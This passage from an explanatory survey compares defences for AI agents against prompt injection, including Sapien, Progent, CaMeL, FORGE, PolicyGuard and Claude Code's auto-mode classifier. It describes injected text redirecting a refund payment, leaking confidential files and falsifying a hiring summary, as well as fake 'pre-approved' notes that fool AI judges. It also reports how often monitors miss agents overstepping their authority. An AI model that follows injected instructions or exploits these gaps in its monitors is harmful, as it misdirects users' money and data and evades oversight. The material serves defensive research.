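Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that forbade all changes. They also planted an email telling the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The policy that forbade only deletion did not block it. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* reports that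 a Google platform for business agents now uses the design.

The policy can't use anything the agent learns during the task. Conseca doesn't have Anna's account number when it writes the policy for her refund, so the policy can fix the amount at 40 euros but must either allow any recipient or forbid the payment. Conseca also checks each action without considering earlier ones. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that this permits a flood of individually harmless emails.

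Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let a model revise the policy as results come in. This is risky because the results may contain injected text. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that decides logical questions, to compare the proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of all calls that P allows, Progent applies the revision automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

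In words, the new policy may not allow any call that the old one blocked. Any other revision is an expansion and needs approval.

Suppose the first policy for Anna's refund allows `send_money` with an amount of 40 euros and any recipient. After reading the payments, the model should narrow the recipient to Anna's account. If the injected text leads the model to allow 95 euros, the solver detects an expansion. But if the text leads it to narrow the recipient to the stranger's account, the solver accepts the new policy because it allows fewer calls. The stranger can then receive 40 euros without violating Progent's guarantee, since the first policy already allowed that payment.

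On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. Shi and colleagues had the software approve every expansion to imitate a careless user, so the result is better evidence that the injected text rarely fooled the model writing the policies than that the solver works. With the first policy and no revisions, 2.5 percent of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6 percent of revisions were expansions, so the reviewer would have had little to read.

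Shi and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that need no more privileges than the task itself, such as persuading a shopping agent to prefer one seller's product among several suitable ones.

### CaMeL and FORGE: where the data came from

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, prevents the model that plans the task from reading untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. When the program has to extract something from untrusted text, it passes the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools. The software that runs the program labels each value with its source and who may read it, and checks these labels against a policy before each tool call.

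For Anna's refund, the program would call `list_transactions`, find her account number and pass it to `send_money`. The stranger's text can't add another payment, because the privileged model wrote the program before the text was read. It can still cause the quarantined model to return the wrong account number. But in Nikolaou and colleagues' version, a value from the quarantined model has a different label from one that the program copied directly from a tool's result, so a policy can accept an account number from the bank's own record and refuse one that a model extracted from a payment description.

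*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks while completing a comparable share of tasks. Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL makes agents less useful and requires developers to rebuild them. Weak models can also struggle to write the program CaMeL requires. *CapLite* (2026) describes a banking attack, run with a small Qwen model, in which Progent blocked the attacker's payment, while CaMeL stopped and returned an empty answer. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) expects this drawback to shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Planning a task whose later steps depend on what the agent finds would remain difficult even with better models.

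FORGE, described in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), lets the agent plan as it goes and tracks the flow of data externally. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with arrows from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Its rules are written in Datalog, a database query language that can follow these arrows over any number of steps.

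Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary. The document contains an instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, opens a confidential file and tries to send an email. One of FORGE's rules amounts to:

deny(a) if external(a) ∧ tainted(a) ∧ secret(a)

An action is tainted if it depends on untrusted input, directly or through other events. It is secret if it depends on confidential data in the same way. The email depends on both the supplier's document and the confidential file, so FORGE blocks it. If the agent had read only the document, FORGE would have allowed the same email. In five trials, FORGE stopped this kind of leak every time, while an agent with only a warning in its prompt leaked the data every time.

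FORGE can't determine which parts of the text influenced a model's output, so it treats each output as depending on everything the model had read. The refund agent always reads strangers' payment descriptions before it pays anyone, so a strict rule against tainted payments would block every refund.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo. They compared a strict rule, which blocks important actions once the agent has read untrusted content, with a looser policy that checks whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. In the results below, every agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of tool results.

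| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks counted as successful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen for each request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, strict rule | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| FORGE, looser policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The looser policy is clearly better than the strict one. Its comparison with the tool list is closer: FORGE stopped about two more attacks per hundred but completed 11 fewer ordinary tasks per hundred. The looser policy's attack success rate would have been 0.2 percent if AgentDojo had not counted attacks as successful when FORGE blocked their calls.

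FORGE's policies are fixed before the agent starts. Palumbo and colleagues accept this limit because they don't want a model writing security rules while the agent runs, as one does in Conseca.

### How Sapien writes a policy

Sapien combines a policy for each request with rules that depend on the agent's history. Before the agent starts, a model reads the user's prompt and the tool documentation and writes the policy. It then checks the draft for problems such as invalid syntax or a missing tool. The model is given no emails, web pages or payment records, so text injected into them can't affect the first policy.

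The policy is a regular expression, a compact pattern that programmers normally use to search text. Here it describes permitted sequences of tool calls instead of sequences of letters.

| Notation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| `a . b` | Call a, then b |
| `a + b` | Call either a or b |
| `a*` | Call a any number of times |
| `a ∥ b` | Do both subtasks and mix their steps |
| `a@x` | Call a, after which the software saves the call and its result as x |
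| `defer(g)` | Continue under rules that Sapien will write later |

A policy can also limit the arguments of a call. It can require an argument to equal a fixed value or to pass a predicate, a small function that returns true or false. The predicate can use saved results, so the model can write a rule about Anna's account number without knowing the number.

### A policy for Anna's refund

Here is a policy in Sapien's notation for the request to give Anna back her 40 euros. It leaves out the check on whether she paid last week.

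```
list_transactions@payments
  . send_money(account=PREDICATE(anna_paid_from), amount=40)

def anna_paid_from(account):
    return any(p.sender == "Anna" and p.amount == 40
               and p.account == account
               for p in payments.result)
```

The agent must read the payments once and may then make one payment of 40 euros. The money must go to an account from which someone named Anna paid 40 euros.

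Sapien turns the policy into an automaton with three states: "start", "payments read" and "refund made". Suppose the records contain Anna's 40 euros and the stranger's one cent, and the injected text has taken control of the agent. The table shows what happens if the agent tries these calls in order.

| Proposed call | State before the call | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Anna 40 euros | Start | Blocked: it has not read the payments |
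| `list_transactions` | Start | Allowed: Sapien saves the result |
| Pay the stranger 95 euros | Payments read | Blocked: wrong account and amount |
| Pay the stranger 40 euros | Payments read | Blocked: wrong account |
| Pay Anna 40 euros | Payments read | Allowed |
| Pay Anna another 40 euros | Refund made | Blocked: no further call is permitted |

A list containing the two tools would have allowed all six calls. For Tuesday's summary, the policy would contain only `list_transactions`, so the agent could not pay anyone.

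If the predicate checked only the name, a stranger could pay one cent from an account under the name Anna and receive 40 euros. Sapien leaves any argument the policy does not mention unrestricted, so if `send_money` had a field for a message to the recipient, the hijacked agent could write anything there.

When Sapien blocks a call, it tells the agent which argument failed and shows it the predicate.

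### Mixed subtasks and instructions found later

Protocol automata on industrial networks usually need to track only the order of messages. Sapien's automaton also has to track saved results, and it may not be clear which part of the task a call belongs to.

In an example from Tiffany and colleagues, the user asks the agent to forward Acme's invoice to the accounts department and to reply to Bob's question. Both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox. If the agent first searches for "Bob", the software can't determine which subtask the search is for, so it keeps both possibilities. After a search for "Acme", there are still two possible assignments, which match the two search results to the subtasks in opposite ways. The agent then forwards message 9. A predicate requires the forwarded message to be the Acme invoice, which is true under only one assignment. The software drops the other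 assignment and checks the reply to Bob against the remaining one.

Some requests don't contain enough information to write a full policy. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list", the first policy allows the agent to open the list and uses `defer` for the rest. Once the agent has opened the list, the model writes rules for the tasks on it.

This means the model does read outside text. Tiffany and colleagues defend this by arguing that the user has delegated the instructions to the list, so its contents are effectively part of the prompt. The defence is reasonable if only the user can edit the list. But if the user tells the agent to follow a notice that an attacker wrote, the attacker specifies the policy.

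Code also can't decide whether an email is a fair summary of a document. For such cases, a predicate can call an AI judge that answers yes or no and receives only the texts it has to compare. An attacker may fool the judge, but the fixed limits on tools, recipients and order still apply.

### The test with a hijacked agent

Most tests of agent defences plant an injection and count how often the attack succeeds. The result depends partly on whether the model follows the injected instructions, so a cautious model can make a weak filter look effective. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed the attacker already controlled the agent and could make it propose any call. They asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

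They also assumed that every AI judge would give the answer the attacker wanted. If an attacker could influence the text used to fill in a deferred part of the policy, they treated that part as permitting everything. They trusted deferred parts filled in from text the attacker could not influence, and they trusted the model that wrote the first policy because it read nothing from the attacker.

For AgentDojo, they paired every user task with every attack goal in the same setting, which gave 949 attacks. They also used Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 longer tasks in which agents work with files and programs such as GitHub and Google Workspace. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so they wrote 212, all aimed at tools and data that the tasks already used. One is meant to make the agent change a job candidate's result from a rejection to a strong recommendation while it summarises interview feedback.

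They decided each case as follows:

- If the attack needed a tool that the policy completely forbade, the attack failed.
- If the policy allowed AgentDojo's known sequence of malicious calls, the attack succeeded.
- An AI model then searched for a permitted sequence in the remaining cases, and any success counted.
- People judged whatever was left.

The comparison was a tool allowlist that a model wrote for each request. The table shows the share of attacks that each policy blocked.

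| Test | Model | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that has nothing to do with the user's task. On Toolathlon, where the attacks used the task's own tools, it blocked fewer than a third of them. Sapien let through 48 percent fewer attacks than the allowlist on Toolathlon and 51 to 64 percent fewer on AgentDojo. Its relative advantage was therefore similar on both benchmarks, though the absolute gap was much larger on Toolathlon.

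This is stronger evidence than an ordinary attack test, because it doesn't rely on the agent resisting anything. It also means Sapien's figures are not directly comparable with Progent's 1.0 percent.

The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from remembering earlier steps. Tiffany and colleagues modelled the allowlist on Conseca, but it contained only tool names, whereas Conseca can also restrict recipients and other arguments. A fairer comparison would have included a policy that limits arguments but has no memory. The model that wrote the allowlists also couldn't correct its first draft, unlike the one that wrote Sapien's policies.

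### The attacks that got through

Sapien let through 46 to 65 of the AgentDojo attacks, depending on the model, and 75 of the Toolathlon attacks in the full test.

| Reason | Share of surviving AgentDojo attacks | Share of surviving Toolathlon attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The attack turned on the meaning of content | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy let the agent read too freely | 16.1% | – |
| The policy was looser than it needed to be | 1.8% | 16% |

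In most of the attacks that depended on meaning, the harm was in something the agent was supposed to write. For example, a user asked for a summary of interview feedback, so the agent had to write to the summary file. A rule can check the file's name, but recognizing a false summary requires some understanding of the interviews. A few attacks in this group worked because the user had told the agent to follow instructions from an untrusted source.

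One AgentDojo attack goal accounts for 36 percent of the surviving attacks. It only requires the agent to put a certain sentence in its final answer. An agent built like CaMeL has some protection. In a travel task that *CapLite* describes, the attacker hid the sentence in a review that CaMeL's privileged model never read.

Sapien often leaves reading unrestricted so that the agent can look around. Some attacks exploited this, including one that only required the agent to visit a web page of the attacker's choice. Tighter rules would block this attack, but they could also stop the agent from finding pages it needs.

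The share due to loose policies on AgentDojo is encouraging because it suggests that the model usually wrote policies about as tight as the notation allowed. The model did worse on the longer tasks, where some policies, for example, named the right folder but not the exact file, so the agent could alter other files in that folder.

### The cost in completed tasks and time

Sapien had a small effect on how many tasks the agents completed. On AgentDojo, they completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy, and at most two fewer with the allowlist. On Toolathlon, Sapien's success rate was within 4 percent of an unrestricted agent's. In a smaller test with all four models, agents under Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy.

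Many of the failures came from writing the policy before seeing the data. In one case, a predicate required the hotel name the user had typed, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". In another, the user asked the agent to update a standing order for rent, but the bank's records listed it as a single payment, so the AI judge rejected the change.

An allowlist can also be too strict. In one case, a TODO list required an email reply, but the allowlist omitted the email tool because unlimited use of it seemed too dangerous. Sapien allowed an email only after the agent had read the list, and only to the list's sender.

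The larger cost is time. The table gives average seconds per task, with ranges across the four models on AgentDojo.

| | No policy | Tool allowlist | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, whole task | 12–62 | 30–62 | 66–144 |
| AgentDojo, writing the policy | – | 18–23 | 43–100 |
| Toolathlon, whole task | 548 | 577 | 679 |
| Toolathlon, writing the policy | – | 28 | 148 |

On Toolathlon, a task took about 24 percent longer with a policy than without one. For a small job like Anna's refund, the owner might wait a minute or more for the policy before the agent made its first call. Once the policy exists, checking a call against the fixed rules takes less than a millisecond. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policies for similar requests and starting the agent as soon as the first part of the policy is ready.

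The policy can also guide the agent. In Toolathlon tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the agent needed about 20 percent fewer steps with it, probably because the policy laid out the expected order. When Sapien blocked a call on Toolathlon, the agent usually recovered within one retry. On AgentDojo, it recovered after only 17 of 54 blocked calls, because most of those calls would have made the change the user had asked for, and the agent had no other way to make it.

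### Refunds that never happen

Sapien can stop the agent from paying the stranger, but it can't make the agent pay Anna. If the injected text causes the agent to give up, Sapien has no unauthorised call to block. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found the same limit in its stateful filter, whose remaining failures were actions the agent should have taken but did not.

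Other designs deal with part of this. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team whose rules require someone to resolve or escalate every incident before work ends. CaMeL checks one call at a time, so it can't easily enforce such a rule. Their extension examines the whole program before it runs and sends it back to the model if some path leaves an incident open. *MENTOR* (2026) instead blocks the call that ends the session until the task is complete. The agent can't declare itself finished early, but it may still fail to do the work.

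### Mistaken policies and vague requests

Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that Sapien depends on the model that writes the policy. A policy that is too loose lets attacks through, and one that is too tight stops the agent from working around unexpected problems, such as a broken tool. They expect better models to make fewer of these mistakes. In one AgentDojo case, the model misspelled an argument's name, which left the real argument unrestricted. A simple check against the tool's documentation would have caught the error.

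*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the risk by writing most of the policy in advance. Only the set of permitted tools and resources comes from the user's request. The other rules are the same for every task, and some depend on the agent's history, such as whether the user still has to approve an earlier step. Before deployment, a solver searches for situations that these rules would allow but that break a stated safety requirement, though it can't check for requirements that nobody stated. While the agent is running, a model still has to supply some of the filter's inputs, such as whether an argument came from an untrusted source.

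How well a rule works also depends on the tool it limits. A rule can easily limit `send_money`, which takes an account and an amount. A tool that runs any program the agent writes is much harder to limit, because the program's effect may not be clear from its text. Tiffany and colleagues removed such a tool from the Toolathlon tests for all agents.

Even a perfect policy would be loose if the request was vague. If the user says "handle my inbox", almost any email could be part of the task. If the user says "reply to Bob" and has messages from two people named Bob, Sapien allows a reply to either one, and one of them may be an attacker.

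The same could happen if the shop owner asked the agent to "refund the person who sent me money last week". Both Anna and the stranger sent money that week. In Sapien's notation, each predicate checks a single argument. If one predicate required an account that had paid last week and another required an amount paid last week, the policy would allow a refund of Anna's 40 euros to the stranger's account. Tiffany and colleagues suggest detecting vague requests and asking the user what they mean before writing the policy, but leave this to future work.

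## The case for learned detectors and AI judges

Most of the attacks that got past Sapien, such as writing a false summary to the right file, depended on what a text meant. Some researchers see such cases as a sign that written rules aren't enough. They argue that when misuse differs from proper use only in its pattern or meaning, detecting it requires learning the pattern or reading the meaning.

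Industrial researchers made this argument first. In *IPAL*, Wolsing and colleagues pointed out that attackers often design an industrial attack for one or a few targets, so predefined rules have trouble catching it. But the physical process repeats itself, and a program can learn the pattern from recordings.

### How a detector learns normal behaviour

In *SoK*, Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to train a detector, one of which uses labelled examples of normal traffic and attacks. The program extracts features from each Modbus packet, such as its source, length and the setpoint it carries, and builds decision trees that separate attack packets from the rest. Someone has to record attacks on the plant first, which may be unsafe.

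The other way uses only recordings of normal operation. The program might search them for invariants like those Adepu and Mathur derived from a plant's design and find, for example, that the water in a tank is below its maximum level whenever the inlet valve is open.

Many detectors of this second kind use a neural network to predict the next readings from recent ones, and raise an alarm when the prediction is too far off. One trained on a summer of the solar inverter's traffic might learn that the setpoint hardly ever drops to 0 kW at noon on a sunny day, and flag the intruder's command that every basic rule allowed. It would probably also flag the same command before routine maintenance.

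### Attacks left out of training

By 2022, researchers were reporting detection rates above 99 percent for detectors trained on attacks. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, suspected that the tests were too easy because the same types of attack appeared in both the training and test data. They retrained three detectors from 2018, each time leaving out one category of attack, and tested them on that category.

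The data came from a gas pipeline with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22 percent of the 274,628 packets came from attacks, which fell into 35 types and seven categories. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, caught 97.8 percent of the malicious commands that change parameters such as setpoints when its training data included that category, but 2.2 percent when it didn't. A neural network's detection rate for commands that change the state of a device fell from 90.3 to 6.3 percent when those attacks were left out of its training data.

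Two of the detectors caught nearly all the attacks that sent malicious function codes, even without training on those attacks. Another attack category, which remained in the training data, also used function codes absent from normal traffic. A whitelist like the one Cheung and colleagues wrote for their Modbus device would catch an unlisted code without any training.

The most relevant case involves three types of attack that sent false pressure readings. Two sent wildly wrong values, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, and the third mostly sent values within the normal range, such as 7.52. When Kus and colleagues left each type out of training in turn, the detectors still caught the wildly wrong values, but their detection of the plausible ones dropped sharply. Training on out-of-range readings did not teach them to recognise false readings inside the range. Sen and colleagues' written rules had missed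 the same kind of attack.

Kus and colleagues concluded that the detectors had mostly learned signatures of known attacks. They used one dataset and tested only detectors trained on attacks, so their results don't establish how well detectors trained only on normal data perform.

### Simple range checks against complex detectors

Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, examined that second group. They found 70 published detectors that learn from normal data, all of them complex, and asked whether the complexity was necessary. For comparison, they built four very simple detectors, which check each sensor or actuator separately:

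- MinMax checks whether a value is within the range seen in training.
- Gradient checks how fast the value changes.
- Steadytime checks how long it stays the same.
- Histogram checks how often each value occurs in a given period.

All four use a generous margin. For MinMax, the limits are

lower = min − (max − min)/2

upper = max + (max − min)/2

which doubles the observed range. If the inverter's recorded setpoints lay between 10 and 30 kW, MinMax would accept anything from 0 to 40 kW. It would miss the intruder's 0 kW command and also a setpoint of 38 kW, which a rule from the data sheet would catch.

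The main test used SWaT, a popular dataset from a water treatment testbed that includes 36 attacks. MinMax alone caught 23, and the four checks together caught 27. Twelve complex detectors from earlier papers caught between 13 and 32, averaging 25.0. Wolsing and colleagues also ran the simple checks and three complex detectors on other datasets. The table shows the share of attacks each caught.

| Dataset | Four simple checks | Seq2SeqNN | TABOR | PASAD |
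|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWaT, water treatment | 75% | 72% | 67% | 44% |
| WADI, water distribution | 64% | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| WDT, network and physical attacks | 22% | 4% | 18% | 12% |
| HAI, power generation and storage | 86% | 4% | 70% | 4% |

On SWaT, the simple checks raised 23 false alarms and Seq2SeqNN, a neural network, raised 37. The researchers had excluded seven of the 51 sensors and actuators because their behaviour changed after training. This is common practice, but a plant operator could not so easily avoid the false alarms from those devices.

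The simple checks did well largely because many of the attacks crudely pushed a value far outside its usual range, froze it or made it jump. Wolsing and colleagues reply that real attacks can be crude as well, and cite an intruder who raised the sodium hydroxide setting at a Florida water plant about a hundredfold. That is a good reason to install range checks. But because many of the attacks in SWaT are crude, a high score on it is weak evidence that a complex detector can catch misuse within the limits. Still, some of the complex detectors did better than the simple checks. The best caught five more attacks, and together the twelve missed only one.

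A year later, Lamberts and colleagues surveyed 609 papers and found that they used an average of only 1.3 datasets each. Most of the papers therefore did not show that their detectors worked at a second plant.

### TraceAegis: learning an agent's usual steps

*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to AI agents. Its software collects records of normal tool calls and learns which tools the agent uses in which order, and which circumstances lead to which action.

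One of the agents used to test TraceAegis reads a patient's symptoms and recommends a hospital department. TraceAegis first sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which they normally come, and splits each record into short sequences. A language model extracts a condition from each sequence, for example that knee pain led to orthopaedics. It merges similar cases, so the final rule might be that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. When a new record arrives, TraceAegis checks the order of the calls. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the circumstances match the rule. A record in which the agent recommends the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain fails the second check.

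The other test agent handles purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent, the dataset contains 1,300 normal records, 150 with an unfamiliar sequence of calls, and 150 with a familiar sequence but a wrong decision. Liu and colleagues compared TraceAegis with language models that judged the records without it. They did not publish false-alarm rates. The rates below are calculated from their precision and accuracy figures, which imply that each test included 300 normal records.

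| Agent | Language model | Model alone: caught | False alarms | With TraceAegis: caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | DeepSeek-V3 | 77.7% | 5.0% | 96.3% | 3.3% |
| Clinic | GPT-OSS-120B | 77.7% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 7.7% |
| Clinic | Gemma 3 27B | 76.0% | 52.3% | 93.3% | 36.0% |
| Purchasing | DeepSeek-V3 | 75.7% | 4.0% | 93.3% | 7.0% |
| Purchasing | GPT-OSS-120B | 49.0% | 2.3% | 93.3% | 6.0% |

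TraceAegis caught far more, but it also raised more false alarms for three of the five pairs. In the purchasing test, it found all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every model, but with DeepSeek-V3 it missed 20 of the 150 wrong decisions that followed a familiar sequence.

Those wrong decisions were blatant. One sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry, and another sent a request for a supplier audit to the equipment division. A stateful rule could catch the second, because an earlier tool call returns the division responsible for the item. The test doesn't show whether TraceAegis would detect an agent that orders the wrong laptops from the right division.

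Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on an agent that looks for security flaws at a technology company. The company's testers created 140 sequences with abnormal steps, and TraceAegis flagged 132. In one sequence, a hidden instruction made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. A fixed rule about the order of steps would have caught that attack, but someone would have had to think of the rule first.

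New records can add relationships to TraceAegis's learned model of normal behaviour but never remove any, so if an attack gets into the training records, later examples of good behaviour won't correct the mistake.

### Whether the content of tool calls helps

A detector that uses only the names of tools and the size of their responses would need little computation and would protect users' privacy. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) tested how much such a detector would miss. The main dataset had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, all using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

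Zavrak trained one set of detectors on metadata: the tool's name, the length of the response and a number computed from the arguments that does not preserve their meaning. Another set used sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the arguments and responses. Zavrak compared the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

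A neural network scored 0.640 with metadata, and the same type of network scored 0.917 with content. XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees, scored 0.975, catching 92.7 percent of attacked sessions with false alarms on 7.1 percent of normal ones. That many false alarms could still be a heavy burden where attacks are rare.

The metadata score was much higher, at 0.898, when sessions from the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because the detector had partly learned which tools went with which task. Zavrak therefore kept the test tasks separate from the training tasks, a precaution that matters for any detector of this kind.

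Part of the benefit of content may come from how the dataset was built. The normal sessions came from eight language models, but all the attacked sessions came from one, so a detector could score well partly by recognising that model's style, as Zavrak acknowledges. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best detector reached only 0.784. It caught 61.3 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 21.1 percent of normal sessions.

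The results also depended on what the attacker changed. In one test run, the neural network caught 86.9 percent of attacks that altered both the arguments and the responses of tools, but only 36.8 percent of those that altered just an argument, such as a file path. Replacing Anna's account number with a stranger's would also alter just an argument. Because the detector examines a session after it ends, it could report the payment but not stop it.

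### PolicyGuard: a second model reads the conversation

*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) checks a tool call before it runs. A second language model receives the proposed call, the company's written policy, a checklist for the tool and the conversation so far. It marks each checklist item as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and reports to the agent what is missing, such as the customer's answer to a question about insurance. Calls that only read data skip the check.

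Kang and colleagues support the design with a short proof. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. If a guard sees only A, the lowest average squared error it can achieve is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the error that remains even if the guard sees the whole history, and the second is the error added by ignoring the history. Suppose half of all booking calls follow a customer's confirmation, and confirmation is the only requirement. With the history, p is always 1 or 0 and the error is zero. Without it, the guard's best answer is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25.

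This is a strong argument against stateless rules, but a stateful filter such as NOMOS can also record a confirmation. A language model adds the ability to decide whether "sure, as long as I keep my seat" counts as one. Kang and colleagues note that an earlier rule-based system from Palumbo's group searched messages for keywords, which fails when a customer uses other words.

The PolicyGuard evaluation used 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. The agent should refuse the request in 24 of them and make a change in the other 26. The evaluation compared PolicyGuard with ToolGuard, which checks a call's arguments with ordinary code. The table shows the share of tasks that succeeded in all four attempts and the share of proposed changes that each guard blocked.

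| Agent and judge | Success, no guard | Success, ToolGuard | Success, PolicyGuard | Blocked by ToolGuard | Blocked by PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 73.9% | 44.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 78.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 71.1% | 57.8% |

With PolicyGuard, all three agents handled all 24 refusal tasks correctly in every attempt, and none did worse on the tasks that required a change. Kang and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate. For GPT 5.4, about 95 of the 109 blocked calls came from tasks that eventually called for a change. Some of these calls were premature and some blocks may have been mistakes, but the agent usually recovered because the block message included the next step.

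The conversation was essential to the judge's input. When it was removed in a version without the checklist, the agent failed all 104 attempts at tasks requiring a change. Using a separate judge raised success by 12 points, compared with 4 when GPT 5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist. The gains outside the airline tests were tiny, at one extra task out of 114 in each of the retail and telecom tests.

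### A classifier in place of permission prompts

The largest published trial of an AI judge comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests and describes the same fatigue that AWS warned about. In auto mode, a classifier based on a language model decides instead of the user.

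Fixed rules first allow read-only tools, narrow commands the user has approved in advance, and edits inside the project folder. Everything else goes to the classifier, which works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

| | False alarms on 10,000 real calls | Missed, 52 real cases of overreach | Missed, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
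|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not clearly approved overwriting the project's history.

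Auto mode did much worse in a rival test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, which used tasks that were deliberately unclear about how far the agent's permission went. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, it missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority (81.0 percent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. This was partly because edits inside the project folder never reach the classifier, but the classifier still missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorized actions it did examine. The two sets of figures are compatible because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests.

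Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with 1,053 paid testers in a coding study, where a dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests. The testers refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. Even so, the gap is large, and the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 requests.

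Anthropic also commissioned 720 prompt injection attempts against each of several models. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so these results are weak evidence of the classifier's effect. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative, because attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review, OpenAI's automatic reviewer.

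### When the judge reads the attacker's text

Injected text can fool a language-model judge just as it can fool the agent. Kang and colleagues tried three fixed tricks on PolicyGuard with GPT 5.4: false claims of a supervisor's approval, false claims of verified identity, and a note in tool results saying the action was "pre-approved". The share of refusal tasks handled correctly in all four attempts fell from 100 percent to between 87.5 and 95.8 percent. That was still well above the unguarded agent's share, but a determined attacker would adapt the wording to the judge.

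Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds tool results and the agent's explanations. This keeps an attacker's text in tool results from reaching the classifier directly and prevents the agent's explanations from influencing the classifier's decision.

The drawback is that the classifier may lack evidence it needs. If it had to check Anna's refund, it would see the request to return 40 euros and a call to `send_money` with an account number and the amount 40. Without the list of transactions, it couldn't determine whether the account was Anna's or the stranger's. PolicyGuard's judge could look up the account, but it would have to read the stranger's payment description to do so. Sapien's predicate avoids this by making the comparison in ordinary code.

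Supporters of AI judges have another reply, which depends on where the judge sits. If fixed rules must also approve each call, then

allow(a) = rules(a) ∧ judge(a)

The judge can only block actions that the fixed rules would allow, so even if it is completely fooled, the system is no more permissive than the fixed rules alone. Sapien's semantic checks work this way. Kang and colleagues suggest that PolicyGuard can also be combined with fixed rules, but they did not test this.

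Auto mode's classifier, by contrast, can approve commands that no fixed rule has allowed, because it replaces the person who would have clicked "approve". A mistake by the classifier can therefore let a harmful action run. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

A judge that can only refuse may still do damage. A stranger's payment description could cause it to block Anna's refund. An owner who trusts the judge might also raise the 100-euro cap, and a thief could then steal more when the judge fails.

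## Can permitted behaviour be written down and kept up to date?

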